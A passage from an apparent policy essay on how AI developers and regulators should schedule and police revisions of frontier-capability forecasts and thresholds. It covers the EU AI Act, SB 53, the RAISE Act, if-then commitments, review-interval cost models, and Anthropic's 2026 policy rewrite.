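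The Act lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law. Under Article 51, it must do so when necessary to keep up with changes such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The European Parliament and national governments have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to consider using this power. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in July 2025, when the drafting experts urged the Commission to raise it or use its other options, such as giving companies a quick way to contest the label.

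As adopted in 2024, the Act requires the Commission to check the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year, and to report on the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the computing power needed for a given capability would fall 243-fold in the five years between the Act taking effect and the deadline for the first full report.

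The Code will probably change sooner. The AI Office will review it at least every two years, with the first review due by July 2027, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Office will then invite companies to sign any new version. Signatories can withdraw at any time, so the Office risks losing some if it tightens the Code much.

### Annual reviews in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

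California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the companies the law covers. The department must consider recent evidence, thresholds used elsewhere, and whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will apply to them.

Lawmakers keep using computing power as a threshold, despite its faults, because a developer can estimate a training run's operations before it starts but can't test the finished model's capabilities until much later. A threshold based on capability would track danger better, but the developer might learn of its new duties only after creating the risk. One solution is to use computing power to decide which developers must run tests, and the test results to decide what safeguards they need.

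California and the EU have each adopted part of a working checkpoint. The California department has a yearly deadline but can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact. The Commission can change its threshold itself but has no deadline. If it had a yearly deadline too, it would have to explain every year why 10²⁵ was still the right number.

SB 53 also requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. None of these duties requires developers to forecast when a model will reach a dangerous capability.

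A company could voluntarily add a schedule for revising its forecasts to the framework it publishes under California's SB 53. The law makes large developers comply with their published frameworks, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. California could therefore enforce a developer's promise to reissue its capability forecast every six months.

Legal enforcement may also discourage companies from making commitments. Anthropic keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other laws, and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its commitment to regular Risk Reports. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and says it may go beyond legal requirements. OpenAI similarly separates its *Frontier Governance Framework* from its *Preparedness Framework*. Separate documents let a company try stricter practices without risking a fine, but they also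 leave the company's most useful dates in the document that is easier to change.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The version the legislature had passed in June would have required large developers to review their safety protocols every year in light of changes in model capabilities and industry practice, but companies could have met this requirement without considering future models.

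The June version also defined a frontier model partly by cost. Training had to take more than 10²⁶ operations and use more than $100 million worth of computing power. A fixed dollar threshold also relies on a forecast of computing prices. Suppose a run of that size costs $150 million and computing gets 30% cheaper each year. After two years, the same run would cost $73.5 million, and an identical model trained then would fall outside the definition.

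### When lawmakers move a date

Legal deadlines also depend on forecasts of how long preparation will take. In 2024, EU lawmakers decided that most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, would begin on 2 August 2026. Similar duties for AI built into regulated products would follow a year later. Companies needed technical standards to show that they complied, but the organisations writing the standards fell behind schedule.

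The EU responded with the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have begun. It delayed the first date by 16 months to 2 December 2027 and the second by 12 months to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

In November 2025, the Commission had first proposed that the duties start a set time after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with the same two dates as final deadlines. The rules would have applied sooner if the standards had been ready early. But companies would not have known the date in advance, and those that help write the standards could have gained time by working slowly. The final law kept only the fixed dates.

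Lawmakers would have had better warning if the 2024 Act had required the standards organisations to update their expected completion date every six months. Any delay would then have shown up as a series of revisions, and companies that had prepared on time would have had longer to adjust their plans. The new deadlines for high-risk systems depend on the same kind of forecast.

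## Choosing the interval and the triggers for early revision

The EU had to postpone its duties for high-risk systems because it had tied them to a date. An if-then commitment avoids this problem because it takes effect when a model reaches a dangerous capability, whether in 2027 or 2040. A company that has made one may therefore seem not to need a forecast.

Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment explains why this appeals to people who disagree about timing. Those who think the capability is near can expect protections soon, and those who think it is far off can expect to pay for little beyond some testing. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

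### Why an if-then commitment still needs a forecast

If a safeguard takes six months to build, the company has to start six months before a model reaches the threshold. If it starts only when a test finds the capability, the safeguard will be about six months late.

The primer says that important protections may "take a long time to develop", so it suggests leaving a buffer, with the company acting when tests show that a model is getting close to the threshold. But how long a buffer lasts depends on how fast models improve. Suppose the company acts when its models are two doublings short of the threshold, and the safeguard it needs takes six months to develop. If each doubling takes four months, the company has eight months, which is plenty. At three months per doubling it has just enough time, and at two it has only four months. Whoever chooses the size of the buffer is therefore forecasting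 how fast models will improve, even if the forecast isn't written down.

Companies with if-then commitments have planned ahead in this way. Anthropic, quoted in the primer, said its security and other safety teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next level of models. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) lists six future capabilities that could deserve advance preparation as well as commitments. A company that can't prepare for all six at once has to judge which will come first.

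The objection still holds when the safeguard is ready or nearly ready. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced that new models had set off early warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. A company that has already built and tested its filters can respond to such an alert by switching them on. The objection also holds when waiting is cheap, since a short delay to one product may cost less than a forecasting team.

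Waiting is harder when the danger starts before release. In the primer's main example, a developer without strong enough security should not even store a model that could guide someone through making a weapon of mass destruction, because a thief could copy it. The developer would probably have to pause training from the first warning signs until its security was strong enough.

Lead time also brings back some of the disagreement that if-then commitments were meant to avoid. Someone who sees a 1% chance of the capability within a year and someone who sees a 50% chance can sign the same commitment, but they may not agree to start work today on a safeguard that takes a year. They still only have to agree on how likely the capability must be within the lead time before work should start, not on a date.

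### How often to review

A company that needs a forecast has to decide how often to revise it. Reviews take money and staff time, while an outdated forecast leads to bad plans. The company can use a simple model to balance the two.

Suppose new evidence keeps moving the company's best estimate of when its models will reach a threshold. The moves are as likely to be earlier as later, and past moves don't help to predict the next one. Mathematicians call this a random walk. The published forecast stays fixed between reviews, so the gap between it and the best estimate tends to grow. The model needs three numbers:

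- *s*² is the variance of the best estimate's movement over a year, in squared months. If *s* is 4, the estimate typically moves by about four months in a year.
- *c* is the yearly cost of a one-month error. The cost rises with the square of the error, so a four-month error costs 16 times as much.
- *K* is the cost of one review.

The average squared error is zero just after a review and grows steadily to *s*²*T* after *T* years, so over the whole interval it averages half of that. The company also pays for 1/*T* reviews a year. Its total yearly cost is

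*K*/*T* + *c*·*s*²·*T*/2

Lengthening the interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at *T* = √(2*K*/(*c*·*s*²)).

Let one unit of cost be $100,000, with *K* = 2, *c* = 1 and *s*² = 16. The best interval is √(4/16), or half a year.

| Review interval | Yearly cost of reviews | Yearly cost of outdated forecasts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 24 | 0.7 | 24.7 |
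| 3 months | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 6 months | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 12 months | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 24 months | 1 | 16 | 17 |

An interval of three or 12 months instead of six raises the total by only a quarter, so the company doesn't need precise values for *K*, *c* and *s*. A big change in the pace of AI matters more. If the estimate becomes twice as volatile (*s* = 8), the best interval halves to three months. A company that kept reviewing once a year would then have a total of 34 units, compared with 16 at the best interval. The cost of a review has less influence, since it would have to quadruple to double the best interval.

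The formula comes from economics. *Optimal price setting with observation and menu costs* (Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello, 2010) derives it for a firm that has to pay to find out what price it should charge. *Inattentive Consumers* (Reis, 2004) applies similar reasoning to people for whom updating a spending plan takes effort. Even a small effort can justify a long wait between updates, because a slightly outdated plan does little harm.

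Predictable change needs separate treatment. A firm that expects steady inflation can set a rising path of prices in advance, and Alvarez and colleagues show that it then chooses the same interval between reviews as it would without inflation. An AI company can similarly publish the test score it expects in each month until the next review, so that ordinary progress doesn't count as a forecast error.

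But if the company has the rate of progress wrong, its error grows in the same direction every month, so the squared error grows faster than in the random walk. Unpredictable jumps would also do more harm than the model implies if they tend to bring the date forward, because a late safeguard usually does more harm than an early one. Both are reasons to review somewhat more often than the formula implies.

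### Revising only when the forecast is far enough out

A fixed six-month calendar wastes a review when the best estimate has hardly moved, and it delays a needed revision when the estimate moves a long way in the first month. The company could instead revise the forecast only when it differs from the best estimate by more than *b* months.

A random walk takes *b*²/*s*² years on average to move that far, so the company revises its forecast *s*²/*b*² times a year. Between revisions the estimate spends more time near the middle of the band than near its edges, and the squared error averages *b*²/6. The yearly cost is

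*K*·*s*²/*b*² + *c*·*b*²/6

With the same numbers, the total cost is lowest when *b* is about 3.7 months. It is then about 4.6 units, compared with 8 for the best calendar schedule, and the company revises about once every ten months instead of every six.

Part of the band's advantage comes from revising less often. *On Event-Based Sampling for LQG-Optimal Control* (Thelander Andrén, Bernhardsson and colleagues, 2017) compares the two rules at the same average frequency, in control systems where the rule determines when a sensor sends an update. For a single random walk, the penalty for errors is three times as large under the calendar. In the example, two revisions a year would leave an error penalty of 4 units under a calendar and 1.3 under a band.

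The advantage of triggers over a calendar shrinks when one update has to cover several quantities. With *n* quantities, the loss from errors is between 1 + 2/*n* and 3 times as large under a calendar as under triggers. The ratio is lowest when all the quantities are equally volatile and equally important, and it approaches 3 when one dominates. For a company that always revises its forecasts for biology, hacking, manipulation and automated research together, the loss might therefore be only 1.5 times as large under a calendar. If the company can revise each forecast separately, it can get the threefold advantage on each.

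### When every look costs money

The band looks so good partly because, in the model, the company can always see its best estimate at no cost. In practice, the company has to run tests to find out how far the estimate has moved. If each check cost 1 unit, monthly checks would cost 12 units a year, more than the calendar's total cost of 8.

Laboratory experiments with novices, like the one Active Site ran, are slow and expensive. The Carnegie Endowment primer also describes a cheaper alternative, giving the model written questions about biology that are easier than the task the company is worried about. A poor score suggests that the model is still far from the threshold. A good score doesn't show that the model is dangerous, but it may justify running the experiment. The company can therefore ask the questions often and save the experiment for scheduled reviews and for times when the model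 scores well.

Alvarez and colleagues also work out the best policy for a firm that has to pay separately to check its price and to change it. The firm checks on a date it has set in advance, changes its price only if the error is outside a band, and then sets the date of the next check. The closer the error is to the edge of the band, the sooner the firm checks again.

Suppose the AI company's 2 units consist of 1 for testing and 1 for changing the forecast and the plans that depend on it. Under the economists' approximate formulas, the company should change the forecast only if the error exceeds about 1.5 months, and then review it again after about 5.3 months. If the error is just under 1.5 months, the company should keep the forecast but review it again after about 3.6 months.

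Surveys suggest that firms review their prices more often than they change them. Alvarez and colleagues report that the median firm in the euro area reviews its price a little under three times a year and changes it about once, although they consider the figures imprecise. Reviewing an AI forecast can likewise be worthwhile even when the forecast stays the same.

Some news is very easy to notice. In Reis's model, people respond at once to rare events that greatly change their income, such as losing a job or winning the lottery, but update on everything else only occasionally. Good triggers for revising an AI forecast early have the same features. The 2022 jump in the MATH record was public, rare and huge, so a company could have noticed it without a monthly testing programme.

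### Starting work before the next review

The cost formulas assume that an outdated forecast adds cost at a steady rate. But a safeguard has a deadline, so the company also has to check whether it could still finish on time if it waited until the next review to start work.

Suppose a model is three doublings short of a threshold and each doubling takes four months, close to the pace METR measured in early 2026. The company expects the model to cross the threshold in month 12. The safeguard takes six months to put in place and the company reviews its forecast every six months, so it plans to start work at the month-6 review and finish just in time.

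Progress then turns out to be faster than forecast, with each doubling taking three months from the outset, so the model will cross in month 9. The company learns this at the month-6 review, with three months left instead of six, and finishes the safeguard three months late. It held the review on time and started work immediately, so its mistake was waiting for the review.

If the company waits until the next review to start work on a safeguard, the safeguard can't be ready until one review interval plus one lead time after the current review. The company should therefore start work at the current review if, in a plausible fast case, the model would cross the threshold within that period. In the example, the period is 6 + 6 = 12 months and the fast case is nine months, so the company should have started in month 0. The safeguard would then have been ready in month 6, three months before the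 model crossed the threshold in the fast case.

| Review interval | Lead time | Start now if the fast case falls within |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 months | 7 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 18 months |

Factories use the same arithmetic to manage stock. Willems (2001), in *Inventory Basics*, describes a manufacturer that makes 200 plastic bottles a day, orders plastic every ten working days and waits five days for delivery. Each order must last until the next one arrives, so the manufacturer must plan for 15 days of production, or 3,000 bottles, plus a safety margin. If it monitored its stock constantly and could order at any time, it would need to cover only the five-day delivery, or 1,000 bottles plus a smaller margin. Willems notes that constant monitoring may cost too much for cheap items.

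A reliable trigger shortens the wait in the same way, but not to zero. Australia's electricity operator took one or two months to publish its early updates. If an AI company needs two months to notice a change, test it and approve a new plan, it should start when the fast case falls within eight months. If the trigger might fail to go off, the company should start sooner.

The company should decide how unlikely a fast case to plan for by weighing the expense of starting early against the harm of being late. Suppose starting work on a safeguard now rather than at the next review costs an extra $500,000, and finishing it late would force the company to hold back a model at a cost of $10 million. The company should start now if the chance that waiting will make the safeguard late is above 5%. If being late would also endanger the public, it should start at a lower probability.

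Dutch flood planners also work backwards from the deadline. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes how the Delta Programme, which prepares the Netherlands for rising seas and drought, estimates when an existing defence will stop being good enough. The planners then subtract the time needed to prepare and build the next one to find the latest date for a decision. They want a warning before that date so that they can study the options first.

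The alert thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* allow for the interval between reviews but not the lead time for safeguards, so a safeguard that takes six months to prepare could still be late if work on it starts only after an alert. The company says it applies safeguards before models reach certain critical levels (Google DeepMind, 2025), which would solve the problem if it starts preparing them early enough.

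### Dates, compute, releases and incidents

Nine of the 12 company policies that METR compared address how often to test models. The dates and events that prompt a new test can also prompt a new forecast, but each kind of trigger misses something.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A date | Slow change, and changes nobody thought to watch for | A jump soon after a review |
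| A rise in computing power | Faster scaling | Better tools and methods that use little extra computing power |
| A model release | New risks to the public | Models that only staff use |
| A test score | A sudden gain in a known skill | Skills the test doesn't cover |
| An incident | Harm or a near miss that other checks failed to predict | Dangers that have not yet caused one |

A trigger based on computing power makes reviews more frequent when a company scales up faster, but it does not shorten the time needed to build safeguards. Suppose the company in the last example reviewed its forecast after every doubling of capability instead of every six months, and started the safeguard at the first review. With four-month doublings, it would finish the safeguard two months early, and with three-month doublings, just in time. With two-month doublings, it would start the safeguard in month 2 and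 finish in month 8, two months after the model crossed the threshold.

A review before a release usually comes too late for a safeguard that takes a long time to put in place. It is still a good time to update the forecast for the next model, because the company has just finished a full set of tests.

Incidents are the most persuasive triggers, but they often come last. Haasnoot and colleagues find a similar trade-off in flood planning. Measures of a change's causes tend to give earlier warning than measures of its effects, but damage is more likely to convince people to act. For example, global average sea level gives a clearer early signal than measurements along the Dutch coast. In AI, growth in computing power or a break in pretraining loss may come long before anyone uses a model to cause harm. If the first incident is a rare catastrophe, a revision made afterward comes too late to help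 prevent it.

The Dutch planners want warning signs that are measurable, come early enough, seldom give false alarms, convince decision-makers and fit the way the responsible organisations make decisions. A trigger such as "a major advance in AI" can't be measured, but "a model scores above 60% on this hacking test" can be measured easily. The second trigger still needs a named person with the authority to order a new forecast when it happens.

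Not every warning needs the same response. When the Delta Programme's experts saw signs that sea levels might rise faster than planners had assumed, the programme commissioned more research and left its building plans unchanged. An AI company could similarly respond to a weak signal with an extra test, and start an expensive safeguard only if the test confirms the signal.

The Dutch programme also kept its regular schedule, updating its plans every six years, and some of the people involved doubted that it needed a separate group to watch for signals as well. The case for having both scheduled updates and a watch for signals is stronger in AI, where six months can bring large changes. Scheduled updates also catch problems unrelated to a model's abilities. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out, attackers may find new methods, so a company may need better safeguards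 even if the model has not changed. Lead times can change too, for instance if the engineers who were going to build a safeguard leave.

After an early update, the company has to decide whether to move the next scheduled review. In the economists' model, the interval restarts after each review, so a company that reviews every six months and updates early in month 4 would next review in month 10. But if the early update covered only one new test result, the company should keep the month-6 date for everything else.

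### The cost of reviewing too often

More frequent reviews can make forecasts worse as well as more expensive. Staff test less thoroughly when they are rushed, which is why Anthropic moved from testing every three months to every six. Some tests also take too long for a short schedule. Participants in the laboratory study of novices had eight weeks to work, so nobody could have repeated the study every month.

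When reviews are more frequent, noise also makes up more of the measured change. Suppose the company's true best estimate typically moves by four months in a year, as before, but each measurement of it has a random error of about two months. Between one monthly reading and the next, only about 14% of the variance in the difference reflects real change. The share rises to half when readings are six months apart and two thirds when they are a year apart. A company that adjusted its plans fully after each monthly reading would mostly be reacting to measurement error.

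A company can still test every month if it moves its forecast only part of the way towards each new result. Several noisy results together are more informative than one, so frequent cheap tests can help.

Triggers need similar protection from measurement error. If the company reopens its forecast whenever a monthly reading differs from it by more than 3.7 months, the same measurement error gives about a 6% chance of a false alarm each month and a 54% chance of at least one in a year, assuming the true date has not moved. Requiring two consecutive readings that far off in the same direction cuts the yearly chance to about 2%. It also delays the response to a real change by a month, which the company has to add to the lead time when it decides how early to start.

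## Keeping revisions honest and commitments from loosening

A company can use forecast reviews to escape its commitments, even when the review dates and triggers are well chosen. If it must start work on a safeguard once a capability is forecast to be 12 months away, its staff can forecast 15 months instead. Management can also rewrite the requirement while attention is on the new forecast. The most serious objection to fixed revision dates is that they reopen the subject several times a year, and each time someone may prefer a weaker commitment.

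Economists call the underlying problem *time inconsistency*. A plan that is best when somebody makes it may no longer be best when it has to be carried out, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the problem in 1977. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it says it won't pay for flood defences there. People build anyway because they can see that once the houses are standing, the defences will be worth their cost and the government will pay.

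An AI company can be in the same position if it promises to pause when a safeguard isn't ready. Suppose the promise brings $300 million in immediate benefits, such as easier hiring and more trust from regulators. The company sees a 20% chance of having to pause, which would cost $1 billion, so the expected cost is $200 million and the promise is worth making. Two years later, the safeguard isn't ready and the company is due to pause. It has already received the $300 million, so it now weighs the $1 billion cost of pausing against the damage to its reputation from backing out. If that damage would cost $400 million, the company backs out, even though its original forecast may have been sound.

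Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should follow rules instead of choosing the best policy afresh each year. AI changes too fast for a company to keep the same forecasts, but it can commit to a fixed rule for what it must do when a forecast changes.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

For more than two years, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3 removed that language on 24 February 2026. As GovAI explains, it also moved the most demanding security standard, meant to stop state-backed thieves, from Anthropic's own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry. Version 3 also dropped one of the two research thresholds, which covered a model able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic had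 promised that if a model reached that threshold, it would show how it had made the risks acceptable.

The company kept its existing protections and added the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost.

Anthropic gave two main reasons. If it slowed down alone, less careful companies could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The old policy also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

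The promise had never been unconditional. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second also allowed this when a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under that version, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not follow, whereas under version 3 it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

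Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it by arguing that binding promises are hard to get right in a field that changes this quickly. He thought the old policy had worked well when the target was ambitious but achievable, as with the filters against biological misuse, which needed many teams to cooperate. But Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the required security against state-backed thieves in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. He also described enormous pressure to find that models had not crossed the thresholds, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements.

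Critics replied that a promise to pause is not a commitment if the company can withdraw it whenever it would rather not pause. Some said people had relied on the promise when choosing where to work. GovAI agrees that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. It also thinks the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else, whereas a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment will get less attention. Even so, GovAI prefers an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not have kept.

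New forecasts explain when Anthropic rewrote its policy better than they explain why it loosened it. Relaxing a safeguard makes sense when a company learns that a danger is further off than it thought, but Anthropic's leaders thought the thresholds might be close, and the security that the policy required could not be ready in time. The old policy required a pause in that situation, and the company dropped that requirement. The company already knew about the competition, and Karnofsky said the poor outlook for regulation was not very recent news. This looks mostly like time inconsistency, in which a promise becomes harder to keep as the date for keeping it approaches. But Anthropic did learn from living with the policy how strongly a burdensome consequence can distort the judgement that triggers it.

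Karnofsky had been arguing for the rewrite for about a year, and no scheduled forecast prompted it. A schedule might still have helped outsiders. If Anthropic had reported every six months when it expected to reach the next thresholds and when it expected the security to be ready, readers could have seen that the thresholds were expected to come first. They could then have argued about the pause before the company decided.

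Anthropic has since slowed down, though no promise required it to. In November 2026 it announced a six-week delay, mainly to gain time to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment, as Landymore reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). That shows some willingness to accept a delay, but the pause that the old policy implied could have been many times longer.

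### Revisions that outsiders could have predicted

Outsiders can look for patterns in a company's revisions even though they can't observe its motives. In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus described a test that works before anyone knows the outcome. If forecasters are using all their information, nobody should be able to use that information to predict their next revision. A forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next month should raise it today. In symbols, if *F*ₜ is the forecast made at time *t*, the expected value of *F*ₜ₊₁ − *F*ₜ, given everything known at time *t*, is zero.

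Suppose a company's best estimate jumps from month 30 to month 24. To avoid alarming anyone, the company moves the published date two months earlier at each of three reviews. Anyone who has noticed the habit can predict the third revision from the first two, which means the company held back information it already had.

The direction of the revisions gives a simple check on whether forecasters are revising too slowly. If each revision is equally likely to go up or down, five in a row will all go the same way one time in 16, and four in a row one time in eight. So when the Fed's policymakers raised their median forecast of 2021 inflation in all four rounds that year, that alone did not prove they had been slow.

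Outsiders who check many companies will also find some runs by luck. If 12 companies each publish five sound revisions, the chance that at least one company's revisions all point the same way is about 54%. A run is therefore a reason to ask for an explanation. A run of five also takes two and a half years to appear if revisions come every six months. Checking several quantities at once would give an answer sooner, though forecasts of related skills will often be wrong together.

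Some honest forecasts drift in one direction. Suppose a company sees a 50% chance that a model will cross a threshold by the end of the year, with an equal chance in each remaining month. Each month that passes without a crossing leaves less time for one, so the forecast should fall.

| Months passed with no crossing | Chance of a crossing by the end of the year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 41% |
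| 6 | 29% |
| 9 | 16% |
| 12 | 0% |

Every revision in the table is downward, yet the forecasts pass Nordhaus's test. At the start, the crossing has a 16% chance of coming in the first three months, which would raise the forecast to 100%. Otherwise the forecast falls to 41%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is still 50%. Outsiders see only downward revisions because they are looking at a case where the crossing has not happened yet.

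A forecast date also drifts. If the monthly chance stays the same, the median crossing is always 12 months ahead, so each quarterly review makes the date three months later. From outside, this looks like a company putting off a duty. The company can avoid that suspicion by publishing, with each forecast, what the next one will be if the crossing hasn't happened and no new evidence has arrived. In the table's example, it would publish 41% in advance, and if the next forecast were 30%, it would have to explain the 11-point difference.

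Forecasts that cluster just above the level that triggers a duty should worry outsiders more than a run. For example, a company might have to start work on a safeguard when the forecast falls below 12 months. If its forecasts for many thresholds cluster at 12 and 13 months, with hardly any at 10 or 11, someone is probably choosing numbers to avoid the duty. This check needs many forecasts, so it would work better for a regulator who sees every company's figures than for a reader of one company's reports.

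### Scoring late revisions

The Brier score measures a forecast's error as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Suppose a company and an outside forecaster each estimate the chance that a model will pass a certain test by 31 December. They update their estimates every quarter, and a model passes in late December.

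| Forecast made in | Company | Company's score | Outsider | Outsider's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20% | 0.64 | 20% | 0.64 |
| April | 20% | 0.64 | 50% | 0.25 |
| July | 30% | 0.49 | 70% | 0.09 |
| October | 90% | 0.01 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Average | | 0.45 | | 0.25 |

The company's and the outsider's last forecasts are equally good, but the average score across all editions shows that the company revised late, perhaps too late to build anything. A reviewer should therefore score every edition of a forecast, including those later replaced. But one event can't show who forecasts better. Somebody who said 50% all year would have scored as well as the outsider, and the company's 20% might have been reasonable in April.

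The score also rewards honesty on average. A forecaster who believes the chance is 60% and says so should expect a score of 0.24. Saying 30% instead raises the expected score to 0.33, a worse score. That 0.09 difference is a small penalty for a company that can put off $20 million of safeguard work by giving the lower number. Scores will help to reveal this kind of dishonesty after many forecasts, but companies will still have a financial reason for it.

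### Forecasters who don't decide

The UK took forecasting away from the people who had a stake in the result. Before 2010 the chancellor of the exchequer had the final say over the official economic forecasts, and optimistic forecasts could make tax cuts or spending look affordable. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) now produces the forecasts, normally twice a year. The government still sets taxes, spending and its own targets for borrowing and debt, and the OBR judges whether the government is more likely than not to meet those targets.

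An AI company could divide the work in a similar way. Its leaders would decide which safeguards to build and when to release models, while an independent forecaster would estimate when a threshold was likely to be reached. Leaders who disagreed could publish their own date, but the company's duty would still be based on the independent forecast.

The OBR's record also shows two weaknesses. First, it has to base its forecasts on the government's stated policy. For years governments said fuel duty would rise with inflation and then cancelled the rise, so the OBR had to keep counting revenue that few people expected. An AI company could similarly tell its forecasters to assume a computing budget it didn't intend to keep to. The forecasters should therefore publish a second figure based on what they think the company will do. Second, the OBR overestimated productivity growth for much of the 2010s.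 Independent forecasters have one less motive for error, but they can still share a mistaken assumption.

Companies will object that outsiders can't forecast well without seeing trade secrets, and they are partly right, because OpenAI's loss began to fall faster nine months before anyone outside could have known. But a company can give a few outsiders access without publishing everything. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures of progress. These evaluators would also be well placed to make forecasts.

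It isn't clear who could do this for every large developer. Anthropic says that broader outside review of its Risk Reports isn't feasible yet because no well-established organisations exist to do it. GovAI answers that a commitment to work with such organisations would help to create them. Evaluators who depend on a company for access or income will also hesitate to annoy it, so it would be better for a regulator or an industry fund to pay them.

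Taking the median of several forecasts makes it harder for one participant to move the result. Suppose four outside forecasters expect a threshold in 10, 12, 14 and 15 months, and the company says 30. The average is 16.2 months and the median is 14. If the company says 60 instead, the average rises to 22.2 months, while the median stays at 14. The company could still influence the median by choosing who joins the pool or by showing the others only its weaker results. The median also doesn't correct an error that all the forecasters make. In the yearly estimates of Soviet missiles, for example, even the Air Force forecast too few.

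### Reasons and numbers

Directive 203 requires US intelligence analysts to explain changes in their major judgements, and an AI company could likewise explain changes in its forecasts. If a forecast date moves four months later, for example, the explanation is most useful when it divides that change into parts.

| Reason for the change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Stricter definition of the threshold | 6 months later |
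| New test results | 5 months earlier |
| Three months passed with no crossing | 3 months later |
| Total | 4 months later |

The only new evidence about the models suggests that the danger has grown, although the headline suggests that it has receded. If Anthropic had been required to publish such a statement in February 2026, it would have had to explain why it removed radiological and nuclear risks from its policy. GovAI found that the new version gave no reason for the removal.

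Scheduled revisions may become a box-ticking exercise after a few rounds, with staff copying last quarter's paragraph and changing the date. A reviewer can make that harder by picking one revision a year and trying to reproduce it from the evidence the company cites. If the reviewer can't get close to the company's number, the stated reasons probably weren't the real ones.

Others will worry about false precision. A company that publishes "37%" seems to know more than it does, and a duty that starts at 10% seems to depend on a difference between 9% and 11% that nobody can measure. Rounding to the nearest five points would help with the first problem, but the second is harder because any duty needs a threshold. A 10% threshold is still less harmful than a phrase like "as soon as early 2027", because people can score a percentage afterwards and ask what would have happened if the threshold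 had been 5% or 20%.

### Tightening at once, loosening after review

A company could also make its duties easier to tighten than to loosen. A stricter duty would start as soon as a forecast brings a threshold closer. If a later forecast moves the threshold further away, the duty would remain until an outside reviewer agrees that the revision is sound. The company could still revise its forecast freely in either direction, but a convenient revision would not immediately loosen its duties.

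The argument for this rule is that dropping a safeguard by mistake is usually worse than starting one too early. A company that starts a $5 million safeguard six months early has spent the money sooner than it needed to. If it drops the safeguard by mistake, the public may face the risk without it, and the company may have to hold back a model worth far more than $5 million.

But the rule also lets random forecast errors trigger duties. If a threshold is far off and each quarterly forecast has an independent 10% chance of triggering the duty by mistake, the chance of at least one false alarm over two years is 57%. If every alarm started something expensive that took a year to undo, companies would spend much of their time on the wrong safeguards. So the first response should be cheap, as in Australia's two-stage obligation.

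A worse problem is that a company may hesitate to raise a forecast it knows it can't easily lower again. It would then keep its forecasts too low from the start, which is the kind of pressure Karnofsky described. The main protection is to use forecasters who don't work for the people paying for the safeguard. Reviewers also have to be willing to loosen commitments, or companies will treat every increase as permanent and resist it.

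METR took 73 days to publish its first review of an Anthropic Risk Report, so a company should expect to wait about three months for an answer. In some cases, that wait would prolong a mistake. When Anthropic moved from three-month to six-month testing, for example, waiting for outside approval could have forced one more rushed round. Karnofsky also worried that the focus on stopping theft of model weights had taken effort away from ordinary security. A company should therefore be able to replace one safeguard with another quickly if the reviewer accepts that the new one protects at least as well, and should need the full review only for a net reduction in protection.

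None of this helps if the company can delete the rule. The company could commit to giving notice, say 12 months, before weakening the rule, so that it couldn't escape an imminent, expensive pause by dropping the rule. California might be able to enforce a notice period written into a framework published under SB 53, but a company determined to withdraw could still pay the penalty, which is trivial compared with the cost of a long pause.

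### Limits that are meant to move

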